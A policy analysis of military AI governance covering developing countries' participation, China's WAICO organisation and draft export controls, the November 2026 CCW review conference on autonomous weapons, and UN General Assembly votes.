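The most detailed evidence on military AI comes from five regional consultations that Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organised in 2025, before the REAIM summit in Spain. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran the discussions. Government officials met in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, and companies, academics and campaigners took part in separate sessions. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises what the participants said.

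Priorities differed by region:

- African officials worried most about armed groups getting hold of AI.
- Several governments in West Asia and the Middle East, a group that met in Pakistan, were deeply concerned about AI combined with nuclear weapons.
- Many Latin American and Caribbean governments wanted the talks to concentrate on risks. Some objected to treating greater lethality as one of AI's "opportunities".

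These findings have limits. The organisers were also the governments behind the REAIM summits, and they chose whom to invite. Afina mostly attributes views to "a number of states" without saying how many.

In the consultations and in speeches at the UN, developing countries repeatedly demand computing power and training, protection from weapons used on their territory, and a say in the rules.

**Computing power and training.** Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked in September 2026 for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a fund for capacity-building, which means help with training, computing power, data and institutions. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) cites a UN advisory body's 2024 finding that none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. This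 can be true only if China is not counted as a developing country.

An agreement on military AI could meet a less expensive form of this demand. Officials from the global South told UNIDIR that their countries mostly buy military AI from abroad. They wanted systems tested on local data and guidance on what to ask sellers. A government needs engineers who can test a drone to judge whether using it would be lawful, regardless of which agreements it has signed.

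Governments are writing AI rules faster than they are gaining the ability to apply them. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, compiled 734 AI policies from around the world and found that the global South's share rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024. But an index of 135 countries found evidence that governments were carrying out only 55% of their active AI frameworks, and 45% in the global South, according to Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Both studies cover civilian AI, and defence ministries, which publish less, may do better or worse.

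**Protection from weapons used on their territory.** Developing countries may face autonomous weapons that they did not build or buy. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had pursued retreating fighters with weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that could attack without a link to its operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen its own target. Officials at the consultations were concerned about criminal gangs and insurgents, who they said also use AI for finance and disinformation.

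The demand to keep armed drones from insurgents in the Sahel conflicts with the demand for access. The most direct way to keep the drones from insurgents is to control who may export them and to whom, and India objects to export controls. A workable compromise would ban transfers to anyone except governments and require buyers to prevent resale. It would do more to satisfy governments than to protect civilians, because it would not stop a government from using the weapons against its own population.

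Some developing countries want a say in the rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in writing them. *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) argues that taking part matters in practice because standards reflect the assumptions of the people who write them, and everyone else has to adapt.

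### The 118 countries outside every major initiative

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 of the 193 UN members took part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. Only seven countries took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States.

The seven initiatives were:

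- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and those of the G20, both from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024
- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

The advisory body counted a country if it had endorsed the relevant document. Membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough by itself. The results by UN regional group were very uneven:

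| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The figure of 118 countries is based on only seven initiatives, none of them about weapons, though people often quote it as if these countries had no part in AI governance at all. The sample left out the UN's own work, including the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted. It also included initiatives by groups such as the G7, which a country cannot simply choose to join.

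Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* disputed that the figure shows a problem, arguing that the G7 countries naturally moved first because AI had advanced most there, and that small groups of similar countries act faster. This is a fair defence of voluntary principles among countries that build AI, but not of rules on biological weapons, which need laws and inspectors in countries outside those groups.

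The figure is also out of date. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit in 2026, according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. Even if all 75 countries that belonged to at least one initiative in 2024 signed, at least 16 of the 118 must have signed too, leaving at most 102 outside. The paper also notes that the declaration is voluntary and has no mechanism for tracking whether countries keep it.

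Every UN member can also take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the OECD describes as a platform for cooperation and sharing good practice. It first met in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly limited it to non-military uses of AI, so it gives developing countries no say over weapons. The CCW does cover weapons, but about a third of the world's countries, most of them developing, do not belong to it.

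### Telling real participation from token participation

Five measures help to show whether a country is influencing an agreement or only attending the meetings. An outsider can check most of them from public documents. The table applies them to the "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul. The evidence comes mainly from what governments told UNIDIR a year later.

| Measure | How to check it | Sign of token participation | The 2024 Blueprint |
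|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates sent | Lists of participants, with ranks and ministries | One diplomat who also covers a dozen other meetings | More than 90 countries came; the hosts chose the guests, and some governments reported visa problems |
| Texts proposed | Working papers and rival drafts, by country | Every draft comes from a rich country | South Korea prepared the text after five regional consultations |
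| Amendments accepted | Comparison of each draft with the written proposals | The chair thanks the proposer and the next draft stays the same | The text covers armed groups, a main African concern; no count of amendments |
| Seats on the drafting group | Names of the chair and of those who write the text | A developing country hosts an event but does not draft | Kenya co-hosted the summit; South Korea held the pen |
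| Travel funding | Sponsors' budgets and the number of delegates they paid for | Money for the closing ceremony but not for the drafting sessions | No published count in UNIDIR's account |

By these measures, developing countries helped set the agenda but had little control over the text. South Korea and the Netherlands organised the consultations with Chile, Costa Rica, Kenya, Singapore and Turkey, according to UNIDIR's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024), and some of what officials said there reached the Blueprint. A few governments also commented on the draft online before the summit, but a few others first saw it when they arrived in Seoul.

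When a draft arrives late, some countries cannot sign it even if they agree with the content, because several ministries may have to approve a signature. Governments told UNIDIR that they could not endorse a text before they had a national policy on military AI, or that no office at home was responsible for the subject. Reliance on English made endorsement harder. Some Latin American governments did object to the content, fearing that the Blueprint's reference to nuclear weapons would make those weapons seem legitimate. Afina found that many countries that had refused to endorse the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations. A government that did not sign may therefore have run out of time, and drafters should ask before they treat a missing signature as a refusal.

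Each measure can also mislead on its own. At the CCW, developing countries do well when measured by texts proposed but less well by amendments accepted. Pakistan submitted its own elements for a treaty in 2023, and a mostly Latin American group that included Nigeria and the Philippines submitted a complete draft protocol. But Russia and the United States secured deletions from the final text of September 2026, while most developing countries accepted a weaker document than they wanted. Under a consensus rule, a country gets its way by being ready to block the result, and the countries that most wanted a treaty were the least willing to do that. A count of amendments should therefore include deletions as well as additions, and record who asked for them.

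Who decides what the talks cover also matters. The UN will review the Global Digital Compact in 2027, and Schoemaker warns that a little-noticed procedural decision about its scope could settle much of the outcome before the review begins. A delegation that arrives after such a decision can amend only what is already under discussion.

Most of the obstacles that governments described to UNIDIR would be cheap to remove. The host could send the first draft to one agreed office in each government, in several languages, months before the summit. It could also help with visas and pay for delegates to attend the drafting sessions. These measures would cost far less than the computing power developing countries also want, and the host would not need permission from the United States or China.

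## Judging China's campaign for a larger role for developing countries

China offers developing countries much of what they ask for, including training, cheap technology and a seat in a body that discusses rules. The campaign began in 2023 with a policy paper, and since July 2026 it has had its own organisation in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Designers of an agreement on military AI need to know whether the campaign will draw developing countries towards it or keep them occupied in other forums.

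### From a policy paper to an organisation

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short policy statement, in October 2023. In it, China asked for more "representation and voice" for developing countries, opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and suggested that the UN discuss creating a new international institution. On weapons, China asked only that countries, especially major ones, be prudent and responsible with military AI.

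China then took the subject to the UN, where in July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote and with American support, a Chinese resolution urging countries to help each other build AI skills and infrastructure. That December, China and Zambia started a "group of friends" on capacity-building at UN headquarters. Such groups are informal and can promote a topic but cannot make decisions. *China Plants The Flag*, in the newsletter aicentral, counts the group among the steps that led to WAICO.

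In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and, according to Fluegel, proposed WAICO at the same time. The first countries signed WAICO's founding agreement a year later.

| Date | Step | Legal weight | What it covers on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese policy statement | Asks for prudence |
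| July 2024 | General Assembly resolution | Non-binding | Nothing; limited to non-military AI |
| December 2024 | Group of friends led by China and Zambia | Informal | Nothing; capacity-building only |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Chinese policy statement | No weapons among its stated principles |
| July 2026 | Agreement establishing WAICO | Treaty | No military task in the official summaries |

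As the steps became more formal, they stopped covering weapons. China still publishes papers on military AI, but it submits them to the CCW and other UN forums.

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, used a Security Council speech on 23 September 2026 to ask countries to support the UN as the "main channel" of AI governance and to raise developing countries' "representation and voice", according to *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He also objected to exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to pick a side. On military AI, he wanted countries to avoid an arms race and keep the final decision with humans. In Xinhua's account, he did not propose a weapons treaty or say that developing countries should have more influence over weapons rules in particular.

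Fu then invited more countries to join WAICO, which is outside the UN. China says WAICO is compatible with the UN because one of its three tasks is to support the UN, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. The other two tasks are capacity-building and matching countries that need AI with those that supply it.

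### What the founding agreement sets up

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement for China on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its aims are to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep the technology's development "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body that coordinates communications policy among former Soviet countries, lists more concrete main functions: common technical standards, systems that work together and support for open-source AI.

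China's ministry announced 29 signatories but named only five besides China. The full list in 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* is unofficial and based on a report by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. It contains ten African and twelve Asian countries, and Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* gives the same counts. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to a Chinese government notice republished in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

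| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (the list does not specify which), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
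| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

These are 37 countries, but in November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said there were 38 founding members, so one more has signed without appearing in either list.

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, gave the planned body one point out of a possible five, with one available for each of a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They noted that nobody had settled who would fund it or make its decisions. The agreement has since supplied a charter and members, but the Chinese ministry's summary does not mention votes or contributions.

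These clauses will determine how much say developing countries get. For comparison, China has slightly more than a quarter of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded a decade ago. The bank's most important decisions need three quarters of the votes, so China can block them alone. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published WAICO's agreement. A government considering joining should check whether the agreement weights votes by contribution and who appoints the head of the secretariat.

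**Entry into force.** China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and would work to turn WAICO into a functioning organisation, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree, so the first may be a mistake. Until China confirms when the agreement takes effect, it is safer to treat WAICO as still being set up.

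None of the published aims and functions concerns weapons. "Global governance" is broad enough that members could raise the subject later, but their choice of signatories suggests that they don't plan to. Russia sent its digital minister, Kazakhstan its minister for AI, Togo its minister of digital transformation and Brunei its minister of transport and communications. Pakistan and Laos sent foreign ministers. None of the signatories named in these reports was a defence minister or an arms control negotiator.

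### Xi's pledges and what has been delivered

The day after the signing, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. He also promised centres for applying AI, to be run with six regional or political groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and said China would help 30 countries use MAZU, its AI system for weather warnings. Ma and Zhang (2026) reported these pledges in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, published in the state newspaper Global Times.

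The training pledge is small, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77. Some of those places may be seats at short seminars. Even a few trained officials could make a real difference to a small country that has nobody working on AI.

The clearest evidence that China is delivering on its pledges concerns MAZU, the weather system. Ma and Zhang quote China's meteorological administration as saying that agencies in more than 40 countries had used MAZU's products through cloud platforms over the past year. That is more than the 30 countries in the pledge, so either Xi meant something beyond online access, perhaps a version adapted to each country, or he promised what China had already done. Less than five months have passed, so it is too early to hold the lack of evidence on the other pledges against China.

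Xi offered all of this to developing countries in general, not specifically to WAICO's members. That weakens the suspicion that China is using these offers to get countries to join, but it also gives them less reason to join.

The pledges cover civilian AI, but negotiators could ask China to reserve a few hundred of the 5,000 places for officials who judge whether a drone is lawful to use or a laboratory is safe. This would require very little of China, so a refusal would help in judging its campaign.

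### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, just over three weeks after Fu's speech against "small circles", China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

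A Kenyan ministry could use a restricted Chinese model over the internet without a licence, but the Chinese company could cut it off at any time. The company would need permission from Beijing to let the ministry run the model on the ministry's own machines. An army would hardly accept internet access on those terms, so the controls would affect military buyers most.

This looks a lot like what China has criticised the United States for. In July, Xi had urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Chinese officials can fairly answer that their draft is narrower than the American rules, which stop China from buying the best chips, and that it largely leaves alone open-source models, through which developing countries get most of their Chinese AI. But Beijing could still refuse the simplified licence for a powerful new model.

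The draft is also useful for arms control. A government that licenses exports partly to prevent misuse has accepted that some AI should not go to everybody, and it will have officials who decide who gets it. China could use the same system to keep autonomous weapons software from armed groups. Licensing would also make it harder for China to argue that any limit on releasing dangerous models is a Western attempt to hold others back.

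### Whether WAICO gives absent countries a seat

Chinese supporters of the campaign say it corrects an injustice. An article in the state newspaper Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), says developing countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance. Tsinghua University (2026) presented WAICO as a way to strengthen the representation and voice of the "Global South".

The list of signatories partly supports this. Of the 37 known signatories, 28 belonged to none of the seven AI initiatives that the UN's advisory body examined in 2024. The exceptions were Brazil, China, Georgia, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa. WAICO has therefore brought in about a quarter of the 118 countries that were outside all seven, and no other AI body of this kind has so many of them among its founders. But only about 30 of the 134 members of the Group of 77 have signed. Nigeria,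 Egypt, Bangladesh and Mexico are not among the known signatories, and WAICO cannot claim to speak for developing countries without them.

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua, explain WAICO's appeal by its terms of entry. They compared it with 14 other AI bodies and documents. Some Western-led groups, such as the Global Partnership on AI, admit countries that share democratic values, while WAICO is open to any sovereign state. They then scored how much each document emphasises seven families of principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores into one number:

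orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance 0 and the European Union's AI Act −2. The formula adds the marks for three themes and subtracts the marks for two, so a document with full marks on all five would score +1. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the formula. But it is clear enough that WAICO puts development first, and none of the eight Western-led entries got full marks for development.

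Open entry is an advantage for a weapons agreement, because Russia, Iran and Pakistan all matter for military AI and a club of democracies would not admit all three. But joining WAICO gives a country no say over weapons, because nobody there is negotiating about them.

Supporters also expect countries that benefit from cooperation on AI to be more willing to accept wider rules. This is plausible but untested, and training from China will do little to reduce suspicion of the United States.

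### Whether WAICO is a Chinese bloc

Critics' first objection is that no G7 country signed. The JNS opinion article *Does China's world AI coalition change the global order?* contrasts this with China's infrastructure bank, which several G7 countries joined, and calls WAICO an effort to create "the appearance of cooperation". It adds that António Guterres gave Beijing a useful image by attending the ceremony.

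Pax Silica is an American-led group that works on supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The United States launched it in December 2025, five months after China proposed WAICO, so the dates don't fit JNS's suggestion that WAICO was probably a response to it. By August 2026, though, the two looked like rivals, and IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) warned of parallel digital worlds centred on Washington and Beijing.

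China has invited every country to join WAICO, including Western democracies, but they have reasons to stay away. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, but Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, similarly argues that sovereignty in practice means deferring to states that control information. Both criticisms concern civilian AI, and neither gives a democracy a reason to avoid a weapons agreement with China. They are a reason, though, not to treat a call for "human control" in a speech about WAICO as a commitment on drones.

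India's absence from WAICO matters more for a military agreement than that of any G7 country except the United States, because India has nuclear weapons, makes armed drones and often speaks for developing countries. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article by an Indian writer in The Week, attributes India's refusal to join WAICO to possible security concerns and its other alignments, and warns that India could lose influence over AI rules. India also has an unresolved border dispute with China, and Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO. If India associated an agreement with WAICO, it would probably not join at first.

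Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization are less obedient to China than the word "bloc" implies. Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica, according to JNS. Russia has commercial aims, and its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets (Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026)). Kenya co-hosted the 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, which produced a declaration that China did not endorse.

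Votes on autonomous weapons are the best test of whether members follow China. In the General Assembly vote of December 2025, China abstained and Russia voted against. Only 13 countries opposed the resolution or abstained, including the United States, Israel and Turkey, which are not known signatories. So at least 27 of the 37 known signatories either voted for the resolution or missed the vote. Several signatories want much more than China does. Algeria, Brazil, Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela had all called for a ban by 2020, and Senegal and Togo belong to the West African bloc that asked for a treaty in 2024.

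That vote came before WAICO existed, but the First Committee voted again in October 2026, three months after the signing. This time 163 states voted in favour, compared with 164 the year before. If China had used WAICO to pull its partners towards its own position, the total should have fallen noticeably. Supporting a non-binding resolution has few consequences, however, and a country that depended on Chinese technology might be less willing to contradict Beijing in talks on a binding treaty.

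Critics also charge that the campaign steers discussion from weapons to development. The table of steps supports this, but China was not alone. An American resolution of March 2024 also left out military AI, and the General Assembly as a whole kept the subject out of its Global Dialogue. Developing countries wanted to talk about development in any case. The greater risk is that a government with no office for military AI and only one official to send abroad will prefer a meeting in Shanghai that offers training to two weeks of talks on definitions in Geneva.

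### The effect on a military agreement

The campaign has probably made little difference so far to the chances of a military agreement, and its future effect depends on which use of AI the agreement restricts.

China's campaign could help most with biological weapons, where nearly every country has to take part and China already wants inspections. If WAICO trained inspectors and spread common standards for testing models, more countries would be able to keep their promises. Russia and Iran are members, so the training would reach countries that Western programmes largely do not.

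Most developing countries are already willing to join an agreement on autonomous weapons. The obstacles are the United States, Russia, India and China itself, and a larger voice for developing countries in civilian AI does not change the position of any of these four. WAICO could do some harm if China offered it as a substitute for the CCW, for example by proposing to move the weapons talks to Shanghai, where the United States and India have no seat. China has shown no sign of doing this and still prefers the CCW. The campaign has little effect on human control of nuclear launch, which depends on the nine nuclear-armed countries.

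Negotiators can also ask China to apply its argument that developing countries deserve more influence over AI to autonomous weapons. Most developing countries want to start negotiating a treaty on these weapons now, but China wants to wait until "the conditions are mature". Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan could make this request more effectively than any Western government because they co-founded China's organisation. A Chinese vote for negotiations would be much stronger evidence that the campaign extends to weapons than any number of training places.

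## Choosing where to negotiate and how decisions are made

China had two chances in autumn 2026 to support treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution asking the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument, and China abstained. Three weeks later the CCW's parties met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiations. One press report listed China among the countries that would accept a new protocol, but there was no vote because the CCW decides by consensus.

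The two meetings applied very different rules to much the same proposal. In New York, 163 of the 193 UN members (84%) voted in favour, five voted against, nine abstained and sixteen did not vote. Under the two-thirds rule that treaty conferences normally use, 52 supporters would have had to change sides to defeat the text. In Geneva, any one of the 128 parties to the CCW could block a decision, including four of the five states that voted against the text in New York (Belarus, Israel, Russia and the United States).

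Even a large majority in the UN General Assembly has limited power, because the resolution is not binding. Negotiators have to weigh a rule that lets most countries decide the outcome against one that keeps the military powers in the talks.

| Route | Who takes part | How decisions pass | Results so far on military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 parties, including the major military powers | Consensus | A definition and non-binding elements; a mandate to write an instrument by 2028 |
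| General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Yearly non-binding resolutions since 2023 |
| REAIM summits | Governments that the hosts invite | Each government decides whether to endorse a finished text | Three non-binding declarations |
| US-led Political Declaration | Any country that endorses it | The same | A list of voluntary measures |
| Separate treaty conference | Countries that want a treaty | Usually two thirds, if consensus fails | None |
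| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Consensus among leaders | None |

### The CCW review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years. The seventh opened on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. The expert group's mandate was running out, so the conference had to decide what would follow the elements the group had agreed in September. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of December, when he leaves office.

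Governments disagreed on the timetable. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within a year. They argued that the parties should settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations rather than in another round of discussion, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). A dozen states supported that deadline, while a clear majority backed a slower version, with a protocol by 2028.

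The United States wanted a non-binding text. It argued that governments could revise such a text as technology and tactics change, and apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that well-used autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. The point about revision is reasonable, since changing a protocol would take another round of consensus. The point about speed is hard to reconcile with the US proposal to finish a first version only at the end of 2029 and report in 2031. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, replied that governments can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

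The position of Britain, France and Germany is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It also says that European and NATO states expressed support or willingness for a protocol. Both could be true if a government preferred a non-binding text but would not block a binding one.

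| Plan | What the parties would write | Deadline | Days of talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil and six others | A protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Majority proposal | A protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

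*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the opening session on the Monday over the European Union's right to speak, before anyone had discussed weapons. Its source is Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they worked informally all week. Rauf added that many delegations regard the European Union as hypocritical because it says much more about Ukraine than about Gaza. That resentment probably made it easier for Russia to hold out on a procedural point that would otherwise have looked petty.

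Informal talks also hurt countries outside the convention. Excluding several of them led to a protest on the last day, when Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair. Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Vietnam have signed but never ratified the CCW, so a treaty written under it would leave out these four and many other developing countries that have asked for a larger role.

The mandate then lost a little of its content at each stage. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last two days:

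- By Thursday evening delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all the operative parts of the majority proposal. One bracket offered "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon the screen showed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that the parties would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.
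- At around 2:00 on Saturday the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases in the 2:00 version, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If so, nobody in Geneva could have persuaded the delegation that night, and any pressure would have had to reach Moscow weeks earlier.

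Løvold, whose employer Lex International campaigns for a treaty, blames the United States almost as much as Russia. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans looked for wording that every party could accept. The United States had less need to obstruct because it got its ten days a year and kept the legal question open, while Russia took most of the blame.

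### What China did in Geneva

The consensus rule makes China's conduct equally hard to interpret. The Guardian's report, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, groups China with Iran and the European states that expressed "support or willingness" for a protocol, which could mean anything from wanting a treaty to not standing in the way of one. Campaigners and diplomats blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome, and none of the reports accuses China of blocking anything.

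This is an improvement on the abstention in October, and it fits China's stated preference for making rules in the CCW. But once Russia had refused the word "negotiate", China, like any other government, could sound agreeable with little risk. As far as has been reported, China also did not use its standing with Moscow to change the result. In a paper the year before, China had asked the parties to use the conference for a comprehensive review of the convention, but Russia's dispute over the agenda made that impossible.

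A better test of China's position will come when the expert group has to recommend whether its text should be binding. A government that wants to know that position could ask China to state it on the record in 2027, before Russia refuses again.

### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The parties told the expert group to write, by consensus, an instrument that sets out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. Its report should recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the chair will report on progress at the parties' meeting, which runs from 10 to 12 November.

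The mandate goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements that an instrument might contain. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A diplomat who attended told AFP that a protocol at least remained possible and that the mandate was short. Russia removed the reference to prohibitions, but the conference president, Julien Thoni, still expects the work to separate weapons the law forbids from those it can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

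A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a binding treaty, so the word is less of a defeat than the coverage suggested. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate called for a convention and let the committee vote if consensus failed, and the CCW mandate includes neither provision.

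A binding protocol therefore needs at least three more decisions by consensus. The expert group must agree on the text and then on a recommendation about its legal form, and the parties must accept the recommendation in 2028. A single objection at any of these points could result in a non-binding text or no text at all. Even if the protocol is adopted, some CCW parties might not join it. Not all of them have joined the protocol on blinding lasers, which had 111 parties in May 2026.

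Cost did not prevent a faster schedule. Ten days of meetings are estimated to cost $348,700, so the 15 days in the majority proposal would have cost roughly 50% more.

The case for staying in the CCW is that the countries with the weapons are there. The Dutch government has pointed out that, unlike some other weapons treaties, the convention includes all the major military powers. The United States has argued that the expert group benefits from delegations with military, technical and legal specialists. The strongest reason came from Japan, which argued in 2024 that rules work only if the countries with advanced technology take part. China, Russia and North Korea are its neighbours, and a protocol without them would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs.

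### Votes in the General Assembly

The First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and the full Assembly then votes on the committee's text, usually in December.

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstained | Full Assembly: for, against, abstained | China | United States | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Abstained | For | Against | Against |
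| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Not against | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Abstained | Against | Against | Not against |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Normally December | Abstained | Against | Against | Not against |

"Not against" means that the country was not among the opponents and may have voted for the text, abstained or missed the vote.

Differences of about ten votes in these totals mean little, because they often come from absences. Small missions often have too few people to attend every meeting. In the second vote of 2024, the total rose from 161 to 166 when Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada all voted yes (Podar, 2024, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*). The most important change is that the United States supported the resolutions under President Biden but has opposed them under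 President Trump.

Successive resolutions have called for more without losing supporters. The 2024 text set up talks in New York open to every UN member, and 96 states attended in May 2025. The 2025 text asked the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiation", and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticised it for not arranging more talks in New York. The 2026 text called for negotiations.

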